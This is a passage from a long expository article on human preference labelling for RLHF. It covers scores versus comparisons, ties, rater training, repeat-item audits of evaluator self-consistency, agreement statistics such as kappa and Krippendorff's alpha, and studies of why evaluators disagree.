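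The choice of format made little difference to training when both formats were used to rate the same answers. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of answers, the best model trained on scores got 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons got 92.7. A model trained on scores first and then on comparisons got 93.7. Recording how much better the preferred answer was also helped, since the comparison-trained model got 91.5 without that information. Lambert notes that developers often collect the strength of a preference and then reduce it to a win or loss. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better and 59% if they had called it slightly better. This suggests that the strength rating carries some information, though the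 sample is too small to be sure.

Scores have another weakness that only appears over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. Visitors could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. In the researchers' model, a visitor rejects both answers when

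max(q_A, q_B) < r

where q_A and q_B are the qualities the visitor perceives and r is the lowest quality the visitor will accept. If r rises, more pairs fail, but the better answer stays better.

The votes fit this account well. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change. Individual visitors also became harsher, so newcomers cannot fully explain the rise. Adjusting for the trend in other models' votes cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A rating project that runs for months could do something similar by including the same few answers in every batch and checking whether their scores fall.

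Comparisons have drawbacks too. They can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators struggled to avoid such circles when the answers were complex and good. Comparing every pair also takes more judgments than scoring, since ten items need ten scores but form 45 pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 people judged paintings both ways and spent about 7 hours on scores and 108 on comparisons. Most RLHF projects compare only a few answers to each prompt, so comparisons add less time there. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters agreed more when comparing captions than when scoring them directly, but they were not significantly faster.

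### Ties and "don't know"

Wang and colleagues left out a tie button because they wanted evaluators to look harder at small differences instead of declaring a tie. Lambert describes an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work that also had no middle option. But evaluators who see no real difference must still pick a side, so some of their indifference is probably recorded as disagreement. In 22% of Nvidia's tasks, the evaluators' choices averaged about zero, and the researchers dropped those tasks from training.

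When raters can choose a tie, it is often unclear what they mean by it. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that draws make up 30% to 40% of votes in three Arena datasets and have little to do with how close the two models' ratings are. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, where both models can be right. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also used Arena data but reached a different result. Its median tie rate was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models.

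The two papers may be counting different things. If the higher figure includes votes that both answers were bad, which Chen and colleagues put at 17.1% on average, most of the gap between the rates disappears. Including those votes would also help explain why the draws don't track closeness, since two answers can both be bad without being equally bad. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "both unacceptable" would avoid the confusion.

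Without a "don't know" option, an evaluator who cannot tell which answer is right may produce a non-attitude, an answer with no real opinion behind it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding such an option changed the results dramatically. A lazy evaluator can also use the option to skip work. One person choosing it on easy items suggests low effort, while many people choosing it on the same topic suggests that the project has hired the wrong evaluators.

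### Order, time and training

Wang and colleagues' evaluators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whatever they read last, but stronger models may also have supplied more of the second answers. Showing each pair in both orders to different people would separate the two explanations. If software randomises the order, evaluators who always pick the second answer will split their votes about evenly between the two models, so their habit adds random error instead of favouring one model.

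Reading two 400-word answers takes more than three minutes at 250 words a minute. An evaluator with one minute has to skim, and length and layout are easier to notice when skimming than a false claim is. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers. More than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. Both organisations campaign on such conditions and the sample is small, but developers can check how long their own evaluators take. If evaluators spend no longer on long answers than on short ones, they are probably not reading to the end.

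Training raters can change their labels a great deal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple driving game and then asked them to compare short stretches of play. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to learn to judge a stretch by the points it collected, ten to judge it by how close it came to the best possible driving, and ten to learn neither rule. Everyone knew the same point values, yet each trained group's choices fitted the rule it had learned significantly better than the untrained group's choices did.

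When people moved to a new game after training, they kept applying the points rule but not the best-driving rule, perhaps because the best-driving rule was tiring to apply. In another experiment, changing only the question on the screen also shifted choices in some settings. These effects may not be the same size for chatbot answers. But if training can teach either of two rules, it can also raise agreement on a bad one, so higher agreement after training does not show that the guide is right. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with a researcher on hand, and small pilots that look for the source of each disagreement. If the evaluators are right and the guide is wrong, finding out during a pilot costs less than finding out later.

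### Instructions as policy

Instructing evaluators to put accuracy ahead of comfort is a value judgment that the trained model then applies to everyone who uses it. Buyl and colleagues compare evaluators to judges, who also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw. But judges work under precedent and review, while evaluators usually click on a choice without recording their reasons.

A developer's published principles may differ greatly from the instructions its evaluators see. Lambert explains that once the developer and its supplier have a contract, they agree on long documents of corner cases and priorities, and evaluators work from those. Under the early version of Anthropic's constitution, a public list of principles for its chatbot Claude, an AI model replaced human evaluators in the judging step and drew one principle at a time. This method left open which principle should take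 priority when principles conflicted.

The order of priorities can change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's evaluators put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Evaluators could therefore prefer a harmful but helpful answer during training and rank it lower in the final test. The public knows about this change because OpenAI released the instructions, whereas the guides for Project Lily became public through Cox's reporting.

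Labels can reveal priorities that a guide leaves unstated. Buyl and colleagues count how often evaluators side with each principle when two principles favour different answers. If evaluators choose honesty over kindness in 80% of such conflicts, the project is in effect prioritising honesty, even if nobody decided that it should.

Evaluators are well placed to notice a bad rule, but many have little power to change it. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The two organisations want data workers to be able to organise and bargain without fear of breaching non-disclosure agreements. Users have even less power, because they have never seen the guide and so can hardly object to it.

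### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose the guide for the tick question says only "Choose the more helpful answer." A more usable version might read:

1. If following an answer could injure the user, mark it unsafe. An unsafe answer cannot beat a safe one.
2. Between two safe answers, prefer the one that leaves out fewer steps the user needs.
3. If they are equally complete, choose the tone that better suits the user's message. Length does not count for or against an answer.
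4. If you can't tell whether an answer is safe, press "can't judge", and a nurse will review it.

| Dispute | Does the new version settle it? |
|---|---|
| Friendly petroleum jelly against curt tweezers | Yes, if the evaluator or the nurse knows the facts |
| Whether five paragraphs show more effort than two sentences | Yes |
| Whether "see a doctor if a rash appears" is a needed step or padding | Only if the guide adds an example |
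| A brisk answer against an equally complete, reassuring one | No, because users differ |
| Whether safety should always come first | No, the guide's author has imposed an answer |

The last row matters more on other questions, such as how to fast for three days. Any useful answer to that question carries some risk, so rule 1 will always favour a refusal. An evaluator who thinks adults should decide for themselves whether to fast can follow the guide perfectly and still believe the guide is wrong.

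The developer should also record which rule decided each label, so that judgments of safety can be checked separately from judgments of tone.

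## Testing whether evaluators agree with themselves

Even with clear instructions, an evaluator may label the same item differently on different days. A developer can check for this by showing evaluators some items twice and counting how often each person's two labels match. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the same person rarely rates the same answer twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets, so the evidence comes mostly from small retests and from datasets that happen to contain near-repeats.

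### Running the audit

A basic audit has five steps:

1. Draw 5% to 8% of each evaluator's items at random, with every topic represented, and return them to the queue unmarked.
2. Leave at least 20 other items before each repeat. Bring some repeats back the same day and others a week or two later.
3. Swap the order of the two answers in half of the repeats.
4. Reword a few items without changing what they ask.
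5. Calculate the share of matching labels for each evaluator and each topic, keeping the swapped and reworded repeats separate.

The repetition rate and the 20-item gap come from Ghafouri and colleagues' guidelines. In their cost estimate, five evaluators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Evaluators who are asked the same question again after a few minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After several weeks, they may have changed their minds. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people every two weeks about everyday preferences such as food and work style. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, both before and after it. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, two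 to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those moves may be ordinary inconsistency, since ratings can shift without any event to explain them. Testing at both intervals helps to tell inconsistency from changed minds, because if many labels already fail to match on the same day, changed minds are not the main problem.

Repeating items with the answers swapped can reveal a preference for one position that repeating them in the same order would miss. Suppose an evaluator picks the second answer whenever they are unsure, which happens on 20% of items, and chooses the same answer regardless of order on the rest. They will agree with themselves on 100% of repeats in the original order but only 80% of swapped repeats.

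Rewording a question takes more care. In Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, "Is this response helpful?" can fairly be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy is not a fair rewording because it introduces a second criterion. Giving each wording to different people requires no extra labels, but it mixes up differences between the people with the effect of the wording. Showing both versions to the same person, some days apart, avoids this problem.

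### Turning agreement into an error rate

Suppose each two-way label flips at random with probability e. Two labels match if both are right or both are flipped, so the expected agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Under this model, agreement of 82% implies an error rate of 10%, and agreement of 68% implies an error rate of 20%. The model cannot produce agreement below 50%, so it does not fit the 45% that Alsagheer and colleagues reported for their low scorers.

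The margin of error on the agreement rate, at the usual 95% level, is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) for n repeats.

| Repeats | Margin at 82% agreement |
|---|---|
| 20 | 17 points |
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 500 | 3 points |

With 50 repeats, the true error rate could be from about 4% to 17%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency reliably. That looks too optimistic, because if 40 evaluators all had a true consistency rate of 82% and each saw 20 repeats, about two would score below 70% by chance. Consistency on a topic is easier to measure because the developer can pool everyone's repeats, although several repeats from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

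The formula also assumes that every item has the same error rate. An evaluator who never slips on 64% of items and flips a coin on the other 36% would also show 82% agreement (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5). The formula would again give an error rate of 10%, but the true average would be 18%. Showing each item a third time would not distinguish this evaluator from one who slips 10% of the time on every item, because all three labels match 73% of the time in both cases, but a breakdown by topic might. The distinction matters for training because slips spread over all items shrink every gap between scores, while coin flips remove the gaps on some questions and leave the others intact.

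### What retests have found

The most thorough retest comes from outside chatbot training. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the 60 pairs in each session were repeats, each shown twice per session with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The analysis covers the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions.

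The researchers measured how often each person gave their own more common answer. The average was 99% or higher on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% on three controversial ones. These figures are higher than retest agreement would be, because a person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will often give different answers on two random occasions. Allowing for differences between people, the estimated agreement between any two showings of a controversial pair is roughly 80%. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

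Carelessness does not explain these reversals well. The researchers excluded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, such as giving a kidney to a patient whom it would harm. People had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the reversals were misclicks. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to factors such as age-related benefit, waiting time and dependents, and found that people reversed themselves more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

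The small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is much closer to RLHF, because people judged chatbot answers to their own questions. With their earlier choices hidden, they preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 repeats, or 68%. The formula implies that labels would flip 15% of the time for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. Those rates are probably too high, because switching to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. People agreed with themselves 15 points more often on strong preferences than on slight ones, which fits the kidney results, but the margin of error is 22 points, so the gap could be chance.

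The researchers then kept only the strong preferences to train and test a reward model, and described its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. A model can score above the retest rate, because its prediction has to match only one label, while a retest compares two labels, either of which can be wrong. If labels flip 15% of the time, a model that always predicted each person's settled preference would match 85% of them. This reward model may therefore have had 12 points left to gain instead of one.

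People can contradict themselves within minutes, too. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from the original PRISM project after two years. Participants talked to four models at once, then ranked them and scored each on a slider. The top-ranked model also got the highest score in 68.8% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. Participants' values had no time to change, so at least part of the mismatch must come from the two formats or from haste.

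Yet when shown a description they had written two years earlier of how AI should behave, 92% of the same people agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreeing with a statement is easier than producing it again, however, and nearly half edited the text when they had the chance, though most changes were small. Even people with steady general views may apply them unevenly to particular answers.

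A changed label can also be an improvement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Each annotator's new scores matched their old ones only moderately well, but the two sets of new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either did with the same annotator's old scores. If both annotators had fixed opinions and made independent errors, their scores should not match each other's better than their own. They had probably learned to apply a common standard, which an audit would wrongly penalise if it counted every change as an error.

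### When there is no settled opinion to record

The flip formula treats inconsistency as error in recording a real preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no preference to record. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave practically random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never thought about.

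In other cases people have relevant values but form a judgment on the spot from whatever catches their attention, which is called a constructed preference. In classic experiments, people responded differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", or chose one option and then gave the other a higher score. Someone who wants chatbots to be both tactful and frank might approve of an evasive answer when thinking about tact and reject it when thinking about frankness.

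Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response and propose a remedy for each. Each example below shows one person's repeated ratings of the same answer on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Type | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the ratings or give them less weight |
| Constructed preference | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question, for instance by rating each quality separately, and interpret the results with caution |
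| Measurement artifact, meaning a fault in the task or in how the person did it | An answer that only repeated the user's question got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the evaluators |
| Genuine preference, possibly still forming | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 | Train on it, and preserve real differences between people |

Distinguishing the types is useful because they call for different actions. If a slider is badly designed, dropping evaluators will not fix it. A better slider will not help when evaluators have no opinion about what they are rating, such as a greeting. Deciding which type a real label belongs to is much harder.

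### How inconsistent are the ratings in PRISM?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in existing data using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical. In the PRISM data, they kept pairs of texts that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.90. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%).

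That figure overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 pairs contained identical answers, and evaluators are supposed to score different answers differently. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. The paper does not report how many of the 683 pairs were exact repeats, so the true rate of self-contradiction is unknown. It must be at least 6% (44 of 683) and could be far higher.

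Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with the 683. A robustness check includes 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.90 threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The rate hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.60 to 1.00. If the check measured contradictory ratings of the same content, closer matches should produce fewer of them. The claim that the typical PRISM participant contradicted themselves on 56% of their similar pairs also seems to come from this larger pool of pairs.

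The researchers judged 25 of the 44 exact repeats to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 a genuine preference. They classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They see this as support for their categories, but it results partly from how they sorted the cases, since their criteria included the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They acknowledge that the sorting was subjective and that an extreme non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

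PRISM's design suggests another explanation for the greeting's different scores. Participants first saw answers from up to four models side by side and rated each with a slider, without seeing the number. The highest-rated model then took over the rest of the conversation. "Hi there!" might deserve 100 beside three clumsy replies and much less beside a charming one. A participant could also have used the slider to choose which model to keep talking to. In neither case would the score reflect a non-attitude. Kirk and colleagues had also warned that the slider would add some noise to each person's scores.

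### Does rewording change judgments of harm?

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), US-based raters scored how harmful English prompts were, from 0 to 100. They did not rate the model's answers. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.70, which gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 comparisons across 100 people. In 240 comparisons (35.7%), the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. One researcher read the seven pairs and judged three to be equivalent requests in different words.

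On those three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

| Pair judged equivalent | Average harm scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
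| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. Raters as a group scored the version with the ignored alarms 15 points higher, so they may have seen a real difference that the researcher missed. Without that pair, the share of large differences falls to 13%. The app pair is better evidence because its averages are almost equal, yet more than a fifth of people's scores differed by over 30 points in one direction or the other. Even there, the data can't show how much of the difference came from the wording, because nobody rated the same wording twice.

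In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, and 7.9% of ratings had the order wrong by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpreted such reversals as non-attitudes, but a person who misread the scale's direction for one item would produce the same pattern.

### Dropping the inconsistent evaluators

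Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking result is that removing inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in *PluriHarms*. To get it, they grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated an inconsistency ratio:

ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's scores

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores on prompts picked at random. The researchers then drew panels of five people for each prompt, took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50, and compared panels from the whole group with panels from the half with the lower ratios.

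This ratio does not measure whether people would give the same prompt the same score twice. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to horrific. One person scores them all 95, and another gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second person, arguably the better judge, has far more variance within the theme and may well get the higher ratio, though both might give the same scores again next week.

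The example also suggests why people with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful. The two halves differed by 13.2 points on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency tends to make ratings more permissive and therefore will not average out. But someone who rates everything in a dangerous theme near the top of the scale will tend to have a low ratio and a high average. The correlation may therefore reflect whether raters are strict or discriminating more than how careful they are.

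The abstract also gives 13 points as the effect of filtering, but that is the gap between the two halves. Keeping only the lower half would move the overall average by about half as much. The paper's discussion describes removing only the most inconsistent people, but the simulation removed everyone above the median. The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts for panels from the low-ratio half and 11 for panels from the high-ratio half. It gives no figure for removing a random half, which would show how many verdicts change just because the panel is different.

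The researchers also looked for traits that predict the ratio. Among 97 raters, race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological measures explained little or none of its variance, so a developer could not pick consistent evaluators in advance from a demographic form. The theme accounted for about half of the variance and the person for about a tenth. This is some reason to examine themes before blaming individuals, though themes also differ in how varied their prompts are.

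### Inattention and noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that their evaluators were not paying attention. They answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but give no figures. Some of their own cases, such as the 47 given to an answer that repeated the question, look very much like inattention. Boerstler and colleagues' experiment answers the objection better, because its participants had passed attention checks, confirmed their choices and still reversed themselves on hard cases. Inattention probably explains some of the contradictions in PRISM, but it cannot explain all inconsistency in general.

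Another objection is that statisticians already have suitable tools, including models that estimate a separate error rate for each person or item. Even the plain Bradley-Terry model can learn from a good deal of inconsistency. If someone prefers answer A 75% of the time, the model learns a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, which describes a mild preference quite well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences. If people choose at random between two equally good greetings, the model correctly learns a gap of about zero.

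They reply that a noise model can't distinguish evaluators who have no opinion from those whose opinion depends on the wording, and they have a point. Someone with no opinion about two greetings may pick the longer one every time. The labels then look stable, and no error rate estimated from them will show that the person chose by length. To find that out, a developer has to deliberately vary the length, order or wording and see whether the choice changes. Better noise models can use the results of such tests but can't replace them.

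Random inconsistency mostly cancels out in large samples. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people want chatbots to place advertisements in their answers, split its human labels into random halves many times and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who only wants the average preference may therefore not need each evaluator to be very consistent. But this test would miss a bias that everyone shares, because it would appear in both halves. And a developer tailoring a model to one user cannot remove that person's inconsistencies by averaging across many people.

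### Using the results

If most evaluators contradict themselves on the same items, the developer should change the items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings out of preference data, or asking only whether they are acceptable. Rating completeness and tone separately for the brisk and reassuring answers about the tick would show which rating keeps changing. If evaluators match their earlier answers less often towards the end of long shifts, fatigue is a likely cause. If one person scores far below colleagues on the same topics, it makes sense to give that person more repeats, since 20 or even 50 are too few to justify dismissal.

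No one has yet shown that filtering labels by self-consistency produces a better model, and Ghafouri and colleagues say the question is open. A fair test would train one reward model after removing the labels of evaluators who did badly on true repeats, and another after removing the same number of labels at random. Both models would predict the choices of new people who had each judged the test items several times. Those people should include some whom the filter would have removed, because otherwise the filtered model could score higher just by suiting the kind of evaluator it was trained on.

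## Measuring agreement between evaluators and interpreting disagreement

Evaluators who each judge consistently can still disagree with one another. To measure how often they do, a developer gives the same items to several people and compares their labels. Interpreting the result is harder, because carelessness, a vague question and a difference in values can all produce the same agreement rate.

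### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two evaluators give the same label. With more than two evaluators, it is the average over all pairs. Some agreement is due to chance, since two people flipping coins to choose between two labels would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement. A_e is the agreement expected if each evaluator assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two evaluators agree on 73% of two-way choices and each picks the first answer half the time. Then A_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two evaluators.

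Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of evaluators, even if some of them skipped items. In the 73% example, alpha is also about 0.46.

Alpha also lets the developer decide how much each kind of mismatch counts, which matters when evaluators give numerical scores. Suppose one evaluator gives six answers the scores 1 to 6, and a second scores each answer one point higher. Their raw agreement is 0% and their kappa is −0.16, even though they rank the answers identically. Their alpha is 0.86 if mismatches are weighted by the square of the difference.

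### When the measures mislead

Kappa and alpha can fall sharply when one label is rare. Suppose two evaluators label answers as safe or unsafe. Each is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of answers on average, regardless of how many are unsafe. If half the answers are unsafe, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are unsafe, it is 0.25, although the evaluators are just as accurate.

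Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Such lopsided labels are common in safety work, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). In an extreme case, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

But the low kappa in the safety example is also a useful warning. When only 5% of answers are unsafe, about two thirds of the evaluators' flags are false alarms, which the raw agreement of 82% does not show. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, as more stable when one label dominates. Yet AC1 would rise from 0.64 in the balanced batch to 0.76 in this one, even though the flags are less trustworthy. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that "chance" in these formulas always comes from an assumption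 about how people would label without real agreement. It cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that switching from kappa to AC1 changes that assumption instead of repairing kappa. For rare labels, a developer could also report how often a second evaluator confirms a flag, which is 82% of the time in the balanced batch and 36% in the other.

A published agreement rate also means little without the rule for counting ties. Suppose two evaluators judge 100 pairs of answers. They choose the same winner in 50 pairs and opposite winners in 10, both call a tie in 10, and only one of them calls a tie in the other 30. Raw agreement is 60% if the developer counts those 30 pairs as disagreements, 75% if it gives them half credit, and 83% if it drops every pair that either evaluator called a tie.

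### What projects have reported

The early agreement figures look quite different when corrected for chance. Those below come from three OpenAI projects and from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the rates for the first OpenAI project, in which people chose among four options instead of two. The kappas are approximate because they assume people chose every option equally often.

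| Who was compared | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019: researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI 2019: researchers with evaluators | 38% or 46%, depending on the task | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with evaluators | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: evaluators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
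| Ouyang and colleagues: screened evaluators with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic 2022: researchers with crowd workers | 63% | 0.26 |

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about equally well in the first two projects, although 60% looks much worse than 73%. Their agreement with the evaluators improved. The projects are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed and Stiennon and colleagues excluded every comparison that either person called a tie. Anthropic called its own 63% agreement rate poor. It had not selected its crowd workers for agreement, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were.

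Agreement depends as much on the difficulty of the items as on the evaluators. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so a developer can raise its published agreement rate by choosing easier pairs.

Recent agreement rates for open-ended work are no higher. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared long AI-written research reports. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and each had to prefer one report. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa 0.428. Kappa was higher on law (0.503) and science (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The researchers had deliberately paired reports of similar quality, which makes agreement harder.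 In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 crowd workers rated AI assistants' answers, the alpha between one person and the average of the others was only 0.320.

Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels, but the real limit could be much higher because their test compares the model's choice with the majority of three experts. If every pair is equally contentious, each expert picks the more popular report 83% of the time, and a model that always picked it would match 92% of the majority verdicts. If the experts all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the limit is about 71%. Both cases produce the same agreement rate, so that rate alone is not enough to tell how much their model, which scores 65.68%, could still improve.

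An average can also be very stable while individuals disagree. In *LLMAdBench*, the reliability between random halves was 0.975 for advertisements marked as sponsored and 0.966 for unmarked ones. But the most popular of the four positions for an unmarked advertisement was late in the answer, which scored 0.352, compared with 0.281 for the end of the answer. Ignoring ties, those scores imply that people prefer "late" to "end" 56% of the time. If that held for every conversation, two people would agree on about 51% of these choices (0.56² + 0.44²), yet large samples would keep finding the same small majority.

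### Why evaluators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed count of the causes of disagreement. It examines two datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of answers. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, the researchers found that evaluators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several causes, so the shares for each cause add up to more than 100%.

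| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request was vague | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse or comply | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

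Differences of taste, above all over length, are the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Conflicts over values appear mainly in the rows about refusals, which are nearly empty for HelpSteer2, so the share of such conflicts probably depends heavily on which prompts a project includes. Each dataset's sample held only 50 to 100 pairs, so a share of 44% could be off by 10 to 14 points.

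Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than evaluators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) interprets the results similarly, putting pure annotation error at under 25% of the disputed cases. But the last row of the table counts errors in the models' answers, which some evaluators missed or thought unimportant. The scheme has no category for an evaluator who clicked the wrong button or didn't read to the end. If that happened on a pair where one answer was much longer, a researcher looking for a sensible cause would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. The study is good evidence that many disputes have a plausible reason behind them, but it tells us little about how many are slips.

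Later work has refined the categories without counting them. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done such work. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

- Error: the evaluator did not follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the answer.
- Impossibility: the item itself lacks the information needed to judge it.
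- Subjectivity: the answer depends on the evaluator's values, beliefs or feelings.
- Identity: the wrong kind of evaluator gave the label, for instance an AI where the project wanted human preferences.

The distinction between ambiguity and impossibility is especially useful in practice. If an evaluator can't tell whether a user asking about a tick bite already has a rash, rewriting the guide won't help. The developer has to supply the rest of the conversation or drop the item.

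Some disagreement arises because evaluators have to choose a single best answer. For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. If a prompt asked when the country became independent, an evaluator might accept both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer.

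Chua and colleagues interpret this as coexisting points of view, but the 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority winners. The experiment does show that people often find several answers acceptable, so two evaluators who choose different winners may not object to each other's choice.

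### Sorting the disputed items

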